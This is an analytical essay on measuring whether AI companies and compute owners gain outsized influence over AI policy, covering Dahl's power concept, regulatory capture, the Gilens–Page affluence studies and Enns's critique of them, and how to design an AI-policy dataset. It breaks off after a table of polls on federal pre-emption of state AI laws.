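# Measuring whether AI developers and compute owners gain outsized influence over AI policy

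## What counts as outsized influence over policy?

Governments in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere are writing rules for artificial intelligence, spending public money on it and helping to set its technical standards. The companies with the most at stake take part in all three. They include AI developers, which train large models, and compute owners, which hold or supply the chips, data centres and cloud capacity that training needs. Whether these companies have more say over policy than they should is partly a question about values, but it also depends on how much difference they actually make. Political scientists have tried to answer similar factual questions about business and the wealthy since the 1950s. They still disagree about method, partly because people use "influence" to mean having money, getting meetings, getting one's way or changing the outcome.

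### Influence as a difference

Much of the later literature starts from a definition that the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not have done anyway. Dahl used "power" and "influence" interchangeably. In his example, a policeman who diverts traffic from its usual route has some power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right has none, because they would have done so anyway.

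Dahl then defined the amount of A's power over B as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does nothing. If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president, and with probability 0.1 without one, M is 0.3. M is zero when the act makes no difference and negative when it makes the response less likely.

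Suppose a bill would require developers to pay for outside safety tests before they release a large model. One developer lobbies against the requirement, a committee replaces it with voluntary self-assessment, and the weaker bill passes. But several committee members had complained about the cost before the lobbying began, and the agency that would oversee the tests has no staff for the job. If the chance of the committee weakening the bill was 0.8 with the lobbying and 0.7 without it, the developer's influence was 0.1. If the chance without it was only 0.2, the influence was 0.6, though an observer would have seen the same events in both cases.

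The reporter could see the firm's budget, lawyers and lobbyists. Dahl called such resources the base of power and described this base as inert because it changes nothing until somebody exploits it. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz likewise rejected the habit of treating the instruments of power as power itself.

The reporter could also count the firm's meetings with the committee chair, which are a form of access. Weiler, Eichenberger and colleagues (2018), in *More equal than others*, treat access as passing a threshold that institutional gatekeepers control, so that decision-makers receive what a group sends them. They consider it usually necessary for influence but not sufficient. Researchers like to measure access because it leaves traces, such as seats on advisory committees.

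Finally, the reporter could compare the bill with the firm's request and find that they match. This measures preference attainment, which is complete here whether the firm's influence was 0.1 or 0.6. Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions between 1946 and 1954 matched their votes. They had no record of what each senator had done before a vote, so they used the vote instead. A "chameleon" who guessed how the majority would vote and joined it every time would have topped such a ranking without influencing anyone. Bachrach and Baratz made the same point about a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. A firm that asks only for changes it expects to get will likewise score high on preference attainment, however little influence it has.

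Attainment can also understate influence. Dür (2008) points out in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that a group that fails to get what it wanted may still have prevented a worse outcome by countering other lobbies. Other groups may get what they want without lobbying. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) uses a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities to study how far groups reach their goals with little or no lobbying. Such success could come from luck, allies, public opinion or structural power, meaning officials' dependence on a group's investment or services.

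Dahl's definition includes two conditions that are often easier to check than the probabilities. A's action must come before B's response, and there must be some connection between them. If the committee chair circulated the weaker text a week before the firm first made contact, the firm's lobbying did not produce that text.

### Three faces of power

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. He judged people influential if they successfully initiated proposals, and he found that different people were most influential in each area. Bachrach and Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses anyone who can stop a proposal from coming up at all. Their 1963 article calls this "nondecision-making", which it defines as confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values,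 myths, institutions and procedures. In 1974 the sociologist Steven Lukes added that the powerful may also shape what other people want, so that no conflict arises.

These became known as the three faces of power: winning open decisions, controlling the agenda and shaping preferences. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that Dahl's 1957 definition already covers all three, so the dispute was not about the concept. Lukes conceded that it covers them, though he thought the definition too broad to guide research. Baldwin seems right. If a firm's quiet warning raises the chance that nobody introduces a testing bill from 0.5 to 0.9, M is 0.4, as it would be for an equal change in the chance of winning a vote, though the evidence differs between the faces.

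Decisions made in the open leave the most public records. In the United States, lobbyists must register and report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, while the EU requires lobbyists to join its Transparency Register before they can meet commissioners and other senior officials. Super PACs report their donors and spending. These US political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and take written comments before making it final, and the European Commission runs public consultations for a similar purpose. Standards bodies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States and CEN and CENELEC in Europe, publish the technical documents that companies use to show that a product is sound or complies with the law.

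Agenda control leaves far less evidence. Dür gives the example of a researcher who samples cases from the European Commission's database of proposals. The sample omits any initiative that lobbyists stopped before the Commission adopted it, so the researcher will underestimate influence. Inaction is also hard to interpret. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the term "nondecision" mixes covert control with a general bias in the system. If a legislature has no AI bill, a firm may have blocked one, or legislators may have had other priorities.

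Shaping preferences is even harder to measure. Records of advertising contracts and research grants show the effort to persuade, but nobody has to report a change of mind. This kind of influence also need not be harmful, since a firm that persuades officials of something true has still influenced them. Lukes at first defined power over people as always working against their interests, but he withdrew this in 2005, citing teaching and parenting among the counterexamples.

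### When influence becomes capture

Regulatory capture is a narrower and graver charge. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, by that industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should, they argue, do three things:

- offer a model of the public interest that is open to refutation;
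- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, with intent, in a way that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the move.

Evidence that a rule matches a firm's wishes does not meet this test, and neither does evidence of a motive. Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it could be made useful to the railroads. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected the Commission to serve the railroads, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

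Any of these conditions could fail in the case of the invented bill. If the outside tests would have cost a great deal and caught nothing, dropping them may have served the public, and the firm would have had influence without capture. If the committee was 70% likely to drop them anyway, the firm's part in the shift may be too small to count. The public interest is the hardest condition to define. Writing for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works for an agency enforcing an existing law but helps less with a bill still in committee, and much of AI policy is at that stage or earlier. Experts also disagree about what AI regulation is for. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 and collected 14 distinct public-interest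 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but other goals included innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty, which can conflict with it.

Capture also varies in degree, and it can make rules either stricter or looser. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when regulation still benefits the public on balance, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping the rules or replacing them entirely. Older theory focused on incumbents who obtain strict rules to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. The same three requirements therefore apply to an AI developer that campaigns for licensing and to one that campaigns against it.

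The authors admit that such a high bar will miss some real cases, so failing to prove capture is weak evidence that it is absent. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, sets a lower bar. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Its categories include narrative framing and contested readings of existing law, and the researchers say they do not try to quantify how far capture occurs. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about the level of industry influence. The two findings are compatible because Birhane and colleagues counted tactics in the news, while the experts, interviewed two years earlier, were judging results.

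### The case for industry input

Some influence is useful. Wei and colleagues call industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and shows them what companies are doing. If the developer in the invented case had shown the committee that no laboratory could yet run the tests, dropping the duty would have been sensible, but M would still have been positive.

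This is a good reason not to treat zero influence as the ideal, but a weaker reason to trust the channel. Groups also trade expertise for access, on the model that Weiler and colleagues use, and those with more staff can supply more of it. In nine of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts named managing information as a way that industry exerts influence. It matters a lot whether officials could have learned the same thing from someone with no stake in the answer. If they could not, it is hard even in principle to separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the firm that chose which facts to present.

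### Outsized compared with what?

Influence can be called outsized only relative to a benchmark, and scholars have disagreed about the same facts because they lacked one. Dür describes a case study of an oil companies' forum that fended off a European compensation fund for oil spills, which it had vehemently opposed. The study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thought that a group that achieved its aims should count as highly influential.

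Four benchmarks are in common use or easy to defend. Suppose researchers had established that, for bills like the invented one, AI firms together raise the chance of weakening by 0.3. This figure and the others below are invented.

| Benchmark | What the 0.3 is set against | Outsized? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per citizen | The firms' staff and owners, counted as ordinary voters, would shift the chance by almost nothing | Yes |
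| Parity with other interests | Consumer and safety groups shift it by 0.3 the other way | No |
| Comparable industries | Drug makers shift similar bills by 0.4 | No |
| The industry's own past | The same firms managed 0.1 five years earlier | Yes |

Each benchmark has a weakness. Almost any effective lobby has more influence than it would if every citizen had equal weight, so we learn little about AI in particular from that benchmark. Parity between groups leaves out people whom no group represents. A comparison with other industries can miss outsized influence if they all have too much. A rise in measured influence from a low base may only mean that legislators have started to write AI bills.

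Weiler and colleagues compared economic groups (business associations and trade unions) with citizen groups in Switzerland around 2010. The two kinds were equally likely to get some access to policymaking, but economic groups got more of it. Measuring only whether groups get access would therefore make the system look even-handed.

Dahl doubted that any general formula could settle comparisons of power. He could make ten students turn up for a Friday exam, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He saw no valid way to say who had more power. Researchers therefore have to decide which actors and decisions are comparable, and justify that choice by the purpose of their study. To claim that AI firms have more influence than banks, they need to compare the two on decisions that are similar enough.

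### Whose influence?

Wei and colleagues count developers, firms that deploy AI, cloud companies, hardware suppliers and trade associations as industry. Investors and individual executives should be included too. Birhane and colleagues mention a super PAC with tens of millions of dollars pledged, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Their term "Big AI" groups OpenAI and Anthropic with Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia. This grouping is reasonable for mapping tactics but risky for measuring influence, because these companies do not all want the same things.

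Wei and colleagues report that industry players seek different and sometimes opposing outcomes. One of their interviewees described duties being shifted from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. A developer might welcome that change, and a deployer would probably oppose it. If a researcher codes both as "the industry", either outcome counts as a win for the industry. It is safer to record each organisation's position on each provision and pool organisations only where their positions match.

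The counterfactual needs the same care. If two firms push a bill in opposite directions, each can have a large effect even though the bill ends up where it would have been without either of them. A study that treated them as one actor would find no influence.

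## Does comparing policy with public opinion show whose wishes count?

Dahl's measure of influence compares the chance of an outcome with and without somebody's efforts, but for any given bill researchers can observe only one of these cases. Some political scientists have tried to get around this problem by comparing large numbers of policies with opinion polls. If proposals that a group likes become law more often than proposals it dislikes, and this holds whatever other groups think, the group probably has influence. The best-known research of this kind concerns the United States, and for about twenty years scholars and journalists cited it as evidence that the government ignores everyone but the well-off. A reanalysis from May 2026 found that the data can neither support nor refute this claim.

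### Gilens's comparison of policies and polls

The political scientist Martin Gilens collected 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy that national surveys had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and called those at the 90th "affluent". Surveys record income in varying brackets, so he fitted a curve relating support to income and read off the three values. He and his assistants then searched news reports, government data and academic papers to find out whether each change had happened within four years of the survey.

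Gilens published his first results in 2005 and a book, *Affluence and Influence*, in 2012. The political scientist Peter Enns has since reproduced his numbers. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, writes the underlying model, leaving out an error term, as

Policy = α + β × Preferences

Here "Policy" is the chance that the government adopts a proposal, and "Preferences" is a group's support for it. The slope, β, measures how responsive policy is to the group. The intercept, α, sets the general level of adoption. Suppose that as support rises from 20% to 80%, the adoption rate rises from 30% to 50% in one country and from 10% to 30% in another. Both countries have the same β, but the second has a lower α.

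Gilens measured support in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share in favour. One unit on this scale is the step from 50% to about 73% support. Across all 1,779 proposals, β was positive for every group, at 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. But proposals popular with one group tended to be popular with the others. Support among the affluent had a correlation of 0.84 with support among the poor and 0.94 with support among the middle group, where 1 is a perfect correlation. β could therefore be positive for the middle group even if officials listened only to the affluent.

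To address this, Gilens kept only the proposals with a preference gap of more than ten percentage points. That left 723 proposals for comparing the poor with the affluent. The slope for the poor fell to 0.02, while the slope for the affluent was 0.46. On these estimates, raising support from 50% to 73% among the affluent increases the chance of adoption from about 32% to 42%, while the same rise among the poor increases it from about 34% to 35%. Results for the middle were similar. On the 322 proposals where the middle and the affluent differed by more than ten points, the slopes were −0.01 for the middle and 0.47 for the affluent. Gilens concluded that when the poor or the middle disagree with the affluent, policy is nearly unrelated to what the less affluent group wants.

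### Adding organised interests

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, added the lobbies. They started from *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful interest groups and added ten industries that had reported the highest lobbying spending, which gave 43 groups and industries in all. Gilens and his assistants coded whether each one favoured or opposed each proposal, strongly or somewhat. The net alignment of the groups is then

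ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

where F is the number strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same count for opponents. The logarithm makes each extra group count for less. The first strong supporter adds 0.69 to the score and the eleventh adds only 0.09.

Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens (the 50th percentile), the preferences of the affluent and the alignment of interest groups each predicted policy when tested alone, with coefficients of 0.64, 0.81 and 0.59. When they put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, while the other two fell only slightly, to 0.76 and 0.56. Support among average citizens made almost no difference to a proposal's chance of adoption. That chance was 18% when one in five affluent Americans supported the proposal and 45% when four in five did. It was 16% when five interest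 groups were strongly opposed and none were in favour, and 47% when interest groups were strongly in favour.

Gilens and Page then separated business groups, such as the Chamber of Commerce and defence contractors, from mass-based groups, such as trade unions and the National Rifle Association. The coefficient was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-based groups. An average business group seemed to have about as much influence as an average mass-based one, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in each issue. Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and organised business have substantial independent effects on US policy and that average citizens have little or none.

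They called their test tentative, and the whole model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Some headlines still said that politicians always ignore ordinary Americans.

### Early objections

The high correlation between the groups' preferences was a problem. An ordinary regression on the same data gives average citizens a coefficient of −0.93 and the affluent one of 1.66. Taken literally, this would mean that the government does the opposite of what most people want. Gilens and Page thought this implausible and attributed it to correlated measurement error, which can arise when the wording of a question or that week's news pushes every group's answers in the same direction. Gilens compared sets of similar questions and estimated that such error made up 17% of the covariance between middle-income and affluent preferences. The coefficients of 0.03 and 0.76 appear only after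 he removes that 17%.

In 2015 Omar Bashir tested this approach on artificial data. He set the true coefficient for average citizens at about 0.4, more than half that for the affluent, but the method estimated it as essentially zero in over a fifth of trials. Gilens disputed the simulation the next year in *Simulating Representation*.

Later evidence suggests that Bashir was right to worry. Enns argues that 17% is too high because it includes real differences of opinion. One of Gilens's question pairs concerned companies that violate people's privacy. One version proposed making violations a crime, and the other proposed laws that could put such companies out of business. Support for the harsher version was 13 to 16 points lower at every income level, which was probably a real difference of opinion rather than an error. Enns then reran the analysis with 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections.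 In 12% of them, the poor or middle-income people had a positive and statistically significant effect. More than half of the combinations produced a different picture from the published one if we also count those with a significant negative effect, which Gilens himself calls implausible.

When Enns corrected for random error instead, using Gilens's own estimates of reliability, the coefficients nearly reversed, to 0.98 for average citizens and −0.18 for the affluent. Applying both corrections produced −10.02 and 11.14, which make no sense. The coefficient for interest groups was 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45 in the three versions. The evidence that organised groups matter is therefore much more robust than the evidence about income.

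Enns and Gilens had also argued in 2015 about whether influence matters if people get what they want anyway. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns asked why middle-income Americans do not vote out politicians who supposedly ignore them. He answered that policy usually matches their wishes because they and the affluent mostly want the same things. Middle-income Americans would then have high preference attainment but little influence. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens called this a poor substitute for influence and pointed to disputes that matter to ordinary people, such as the minimum wage. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that even when the two groups disagree, policy matches the wishes of middle-income Americans almost as often as those of the affluent.

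Bashir counted 185 proposals on which the two groups took opposite sides, and median-income Americans got their way on 47% of them. A 2017 reanalysis by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien also found close to an even split, according to the newsletter Strength In Numbers. But these counts are poor evidence of equal influence. Two-thirds of all the proposals failed, and when the groups disagreed, median-income Americans were more likely to want no change, so they would have won often even if nobody had listened to them.

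### How preference gaps create Simpson's paradox

Gilens's other analysis, restricted to preference gaps, seemed to avoid these difficulties because it needs no correction for error. Enns found a different fault in it, which an invented example illustrates. Each row stands for many similar proposals.

| Type of proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
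| A | 20% | 40% | 0.4 |
| B | 30% | 50% | 0.5 |
| C | 40% | 60% | 0.6 |
| D | 40% | 20% | 0.2 |
| E | 50% | 30% | 0.3 |
| F | 60% | 40% | 0.4 |

The affluent support A, B and C more than the poor do, and support D, E and F less. Within each set of three, the adoption rate rises by 0.1 for every ten points of support, whether we measure support among the affluent or the poor.

A single line fitted through all six still rises by 0.1 per ten points for the affluent. For the poor it falls by 0.02 per ten points, so a researcher would conclude that their support has no effect. The line for the poor does not rise because A, B and C pass more often and also happen to be less popular with the poor. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which pooling the data removes or reverses a trend that holds within each part.

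Enns identifies three patterns in Gilens's data that combine to produce it:

- Restricting the data to gaps of more than ten points pushes the two sets of proposals apart. If the affluent are more than ten points keener than the poor, support among the poor must be below 90%. If they are more than ten points less keen, it must be above 10%.
- The affluent were keener than the poor on more of the proposals than the other way round.
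- At any given level of support, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass.

In the real data the paradox also makes the slope for the affluent too steep, which does not happen in the invented example.

To check that this could explain Gilens's result, Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets with the same averages, ranges and correlations as the real one. In each, the poor and the affluent had the same effect on policy, a coefficient of 0.164. He also built in the higher adoption rate for proposals that the affluent preferred. When he applied Gilens's method to these datasets, the median estimate was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46. The method can therefore make it look as if the government ignores the poor even when their support counts as much as that of the affluent.

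Enns ran two further tests on the real data. In the first, he matched proposals so that support had the same distribution whether the affluent liked them more or less than the poor did, while keeping the ten-point gap. The slope rose to 0.44 for the poor and fell to 0.31 for the affluent. In the second, he kept all 723 proposals and added a "group intercept", a variable equal to one if the affluent liked the proposal more than the poor did and zero otherwise. This lets α differ between the two sets of proposals. The slopes became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

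The results for median-income Americans are less consistent. Matching gives a slope of 0.66, but the group intercept gives 0.25, which is not statistically significant.

The same fault affects research on other groups. Two earlier articles used preference gaps in Gilens's data to compare men and women. One found that women's preferences had essentially no relationship with policy, and the other found a negative one. When the model includes a group intercept, women's preferences have a positive relationship with policy in both sets of data. Enns also applied the gap method to political parties and found no significant policy response to Democrats or independents over more than two decades, which seems very unlikely to be true.

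### Why the corrected data still do not pick a winner

Enns warns against concluding that the US government responds to rich and poor alike, and this warning is as important as his criticism of Gilens.

Three different explanations fit the adoption rates of all six types of proposal exactly. The first is that only the affluent count, since the adoption rate equals their support in every row. The second is that only the poor count, but proposals that the affluent like more get a bonus. The adoption rate is then support among the poor, plus 0.2 for A, B and C and minus 0.2 for D, E and F. The third is that both groups count equally, with an adjustment of 0.1 instead of 0.2. More data of this kind would not show which explanation is right, because support among the affluent is always 0.2 higher than among the poor in A, B and C, and always 0.2 lower in D, E and F. Within each set of three, the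 two groups' support always moves together.

Gilens's data are not so extreme, but they come close. Even among proposals with a gap of more than ten points, support among the poor and the affluent has a correlation of 0.60. Enns simulated three different worlds and estimated the slopes after matching:

| Who affects policy in the simulation | Estimated slope for the poor | Estimated slope for the affluent |
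|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Only the affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Only the poor | 0.31 | 0.31 |

A researcher who saw only one of these rows could not tell which world produced it. The researcher risks missing real responsiveness by using Gilens's method, and inferring responsiveness where there is none by using the corrected method.

Affluent support alone does not explain which proposals were adopted in the real data. At the same level of affluent support, the odds of adoption were about twice as high when the affluent were keener on a proposal than the poor were. If only affluent support mattered, it would make no difference which group was keener. An explanation in which officials ignore the poor might seem simpler in the invented example, where it needs no bonus, but in the real data it too needs something else to account for this difference.

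Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem by using the gap between affluent and poor opinion to predict policy, but this also fails because the model assumes what it is supposed to test. In Policy = α + β × (Affluent − Poor), the coefficient is β for the affluent and −β for the poor, so the model assumes that the two groups have opposite effects on policy. When Enns simulated equal responsiveness, this model produced a significant difference in 31% of the datasets.

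### What survives

The group intercept is now the most interesting number in the data because nobody has explained it. At the same level of support among the poor, the odds of adoption were about three times as high for proposals that the affluent liked more. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to Enns that this sounds close to how people had always read Gilens. Gelman accepted the methodological point but was not sure that it changed the political conclusions much.

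Enns replied that an intercept is not a response to anybody's support, so if it does reflect an advantage, researchers have yet to explain how that advantage works. He also doubted that it reflects one. A 1986 proposal to cut Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, by $700 million had the support of 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor. A 1989 increase in the defence budget had the support of 17% of the affluent and 30% of the poor. The model gives the Medicare cut a better chance because fewer of the poor supported it. It is hard to see how the affluent gain when a cut that 83% of them did not support becomes more likely.

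This objection is weaker for popular proposals. About 81% of the affluent favoured ending the "marriage penalty" in the tax code, and about the same share favoured helping poorer students pay for college. The poor favoured the tax change less than the college aid, but the tax change has a better chance of adoption under the model. That looks like an advantage for the well-off, if the question is whether they do better than others when their priorities differ.

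Its cause is a separate question. Enns finds it absurd to suppose that politicians check the difference between two groups' poll numbers, which they rarely know. He prefers political scientist Robert Erikson's suggestion that proposals favoured by lower-income people face a harder political environment, which could include hostile interest groups, very rich donors and politicians' own views. Gelman described a similar possibility from his own work on voting. The political differences between Republican and Democratic states follow richer voters' views more closely than poorer voters' views, so politicians' positions may match richer voters' views without anyone responding to them.

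Despite their disagreement, Gelman and Enns both expect political influence to grow a great deal between the 90th percentile and the very top, and both accept that Gilens's data cannot show it. Enns thanks Gilens for comments on the article, but neither of the original authors, Gilens and Page, appears to have published a reply.

### The public and organised business

Enns suggests that these data can at least be used to compare the whole public with organised interests. Public support and the positions of business groups are almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so a regression can separate the two. With every variable scaled from 0 to 1, Enns estimates a coefficient of 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups. The difference between the public and business groups is not statistically significant. Correcting for random measurement error changes their coefficients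 to 2.73 for the public and 1.41 for business groups.

This is reasonable evidence that policy follows both public opinion and business positions, but much weaker evidence that the public matters more. The scale for the public runs from the least to the most popular proposal, while the scale for business runs from the most one-sided opposition to the most one-sided support. There is no reason to think these ranges are equally large. The public also includes the affluent, whose views correlate with overall public opinion at 0.95, so officials who listened only to the affluent would produce much the same result.

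The coefficient for business groups may also overstate their influence, because lobbies can side with whatever they expect to pass, as Dahl's "chameleon" legislator does. Gilens and Page raise the same problem with measuring a lobby's influence by counting its wins.

### Billionaires and companies are not in the sample

The affluent people in Gilens's data are much more ordinary than billionaires, although this literature is often read as evidence about billionaires and corporations. Enns puts the 90th percentile of income at $155,400 in 2022. Two teachers in Bakersfield, California, each earning $78,859, would have had a combined income above that.

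Gilens and Page knew this but thought that the affluent could stand in for the truly wealthy. They cited a 2011 survey with 13 policy questions, in which the views of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10% and only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. Some of the 0.91 correlation arises because the top 10% includes the top 2%. They also argued that an imperfect stand-in would make the influence of the rich look smaller than it is.

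Enns used a rare survey of very rich people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Across 66 questions their views had a correlation of 0.67 with those of the general public. Affluent and median views, meanwhile, have a correlation of 0.94 in Gilens's data. These two figures limit how closely the affluent can resemble the very rich. If a and b are two of the correlations among three groups, the third can be no higher than

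ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.94 and b = 0.67, the ceiling is 0.88, so the affluent must resemble the median more than they resemble the very rich. The ceiling is approximate because the figures come from different questions and different decades, but the gap is wide enough to make the affluent a bad substitute for the very rich.

Affluent people are an even worse substitute for companies. Gilens and Page found almost no correlation (−0.02) between affluent preferences and the positions of business groups. They suggested that well-off individuals tend to want less government spending on almost everything, whereas firms lobby for spending that benefits them, as drug makers do for health care and defence contractors do for weapons. Even if Gilens had been right about the 90th percentile, we would have learned little from his result about what a chip maker or a cloud company can achieve.

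The data also leave out any policy that pollsters did not think worth asking the public about. Gilens and Page point out that their list of proposals is broader than what Congress seriously discusses, so it includes some ideas that officials refused to consider. But they cannot distinguish these from proposals that officials considered and rejected. They also admit that the list has too few narrow measures, such as a tax break or subsidy for one or two firms, where a company is most likely to be the only organised interest involved. The list misses most ideas that a lobby kept out of public debate, much as the sample of Commission proposals in Dür's example does.

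## Can that comparison be made for AI policy?

A researcher could fill these gaps in Gilens's data by listing AI proposals and recording what each company wanted, as Gilens did for each income group. But so far there are too few AI proposals to learn much this way, and poll results on what the public wants differ widely.

### Building the dataset

Each row would be one specific change, such as making developers report serious safety incidents to the government. For each one, the researcher would record public support in a poll, the position of every company and other organised group, and whether the government adopted the change within a fixed period. The model is the one that Enns uses, with an extra term:

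Policy = α + β₁ × Public support + β₂ × Company position

If β₂ is positive, proposals that a company favours pass more often than equally popular ones that it opposes.

Surveys cannot supply the company's position, because no poll samples AI executives, and their private opinions would matter less than what their companies ask for. *The 1% aren’t like the rest of us* (Page and Bartels, 2013) describes a pilot survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area, which Page and Bartels ran with Jason Seawright and Enns later used. The survey could show that wealthy people's views differ from the general public's, but its sample was small and came from one metropolitan area. Even 100 respondents would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Page and Bartels said that researchers still needed to learn more about the political clout of the wealthy.

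Income is also a weak predictor of which side people take in conflicts over AI. Gallup (2026) found that 67% of people in households earning $100,000 or more opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 71% in households earning under $50,000.

Companies reveal their positions in testimony, letters and comments on proposed rules. Lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on but need not state its position, so they only help the researcher decide where to look. Letters need careful reading, whether people or language models code them. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter from several organisations to Congress, supports pre-emption (overriding state law with federal law). But it asks for a temporary measure covering "certain" state laws, so a coder should not count it as support for a permanent ban. A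 trade association's letter should count only as the association's position, since its members may disagree. If a company has not stated a position, the researcher should record it as missing, not neutral. The researcher should also record positions before the outcome is clear, so that a company that merely joins the winning side does not appear influential (Dahl's "chameleon" problem).

Under Gilens's four-year rule, a proposal that pollsters asked about in November 2025 can't be counted as a failure until November 2029. A two-year window would give results sooner but would count proposals adopted in the third or fourth year as failures.

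The researcher must also decide which proposals count as AI proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That same week, the House passed a bill about charging data centres for the full cost of new power. A study of compute owners would need to include this bill, though a study of model developers might leave it out.

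### How many proposals are enough?

Suppose the government adopts 30% of the proposals that AI companies support and 15% of those they oppose. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% "power") at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs this many proposals in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

That makes 236 in total. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress as of October. If companies supported half and opposed half, the study could reliably detect only a much larger difference, roughly 40% against 15%. Many of the bills will also lack a matching poll question or a recorded company position.

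The assumed adoption rates are also optimistic, because few AI bills become law. If the true rates were 4% and 2%, companies' support would still double a bill's chances, but the researcher would need about 1,140 bills in each group to detect the effect.

State legislatures offer many more cases. According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), all 50 states introduced AI legislation in 2025, and 38 states adopted around 100 measures. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which the technology trade association TechNet commissioned, told respondents that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year. These figures suggest that about one bill in ten passes. At that rate, detecting a difference between passage rates of 13% and 7% takes about 390 bills in each group, which seems feasible. States also differ in public opinion and party control, so a researcher can compare how the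 same idea fares across them.

But legislators copy each other's bills and coordinate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) profiles Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who co-chairs a national task force on state AI policy. He was one of 203 lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against a federal freeze on state AI laws. His bill, HB 286, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as a leading bill in Congress. If ten states take up the same text and all drop it after the same objection, a researcher learns little more than from one failure.

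A standard correction divides the number of bills by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of bills in each family of copies and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. With 1,000 bills in families of ten and a ρ of 0.5 (both invented), the data carry about as much information as 182 independent bills. Copies are especially unhelpful for measuring company influence, because a company will usually take the same position on every copy. They are more useful for studying public opinion, which varies between states, though few pollsters ask about AI bills state by state.

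### Polls on AI and the effect of wording

In November 2025 Congress was considering whether to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, and several organisations polled voters on pre-emption. TechNet, one of them, wanted a national standard. The campaign group Demand Progress, which published *National AI Toplines* (2025), opposed pre-emption, as did the Institute for Family Studies, the think tank that published *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*.

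| Poll | Choice offered | For limiting states | For leaving states free | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | A single national development policy, or 50 states mandating their own | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Demand Progress | States should not, or should, be allowed to make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| Demand Progress | A single national standard, or a federal minimum that states may add to | 34% | 53% | 13% |
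| Institute for Family Studies | Support or oppose a provision in a military spending bill that would block states from regulating AI | 19% | 57% | 24% |

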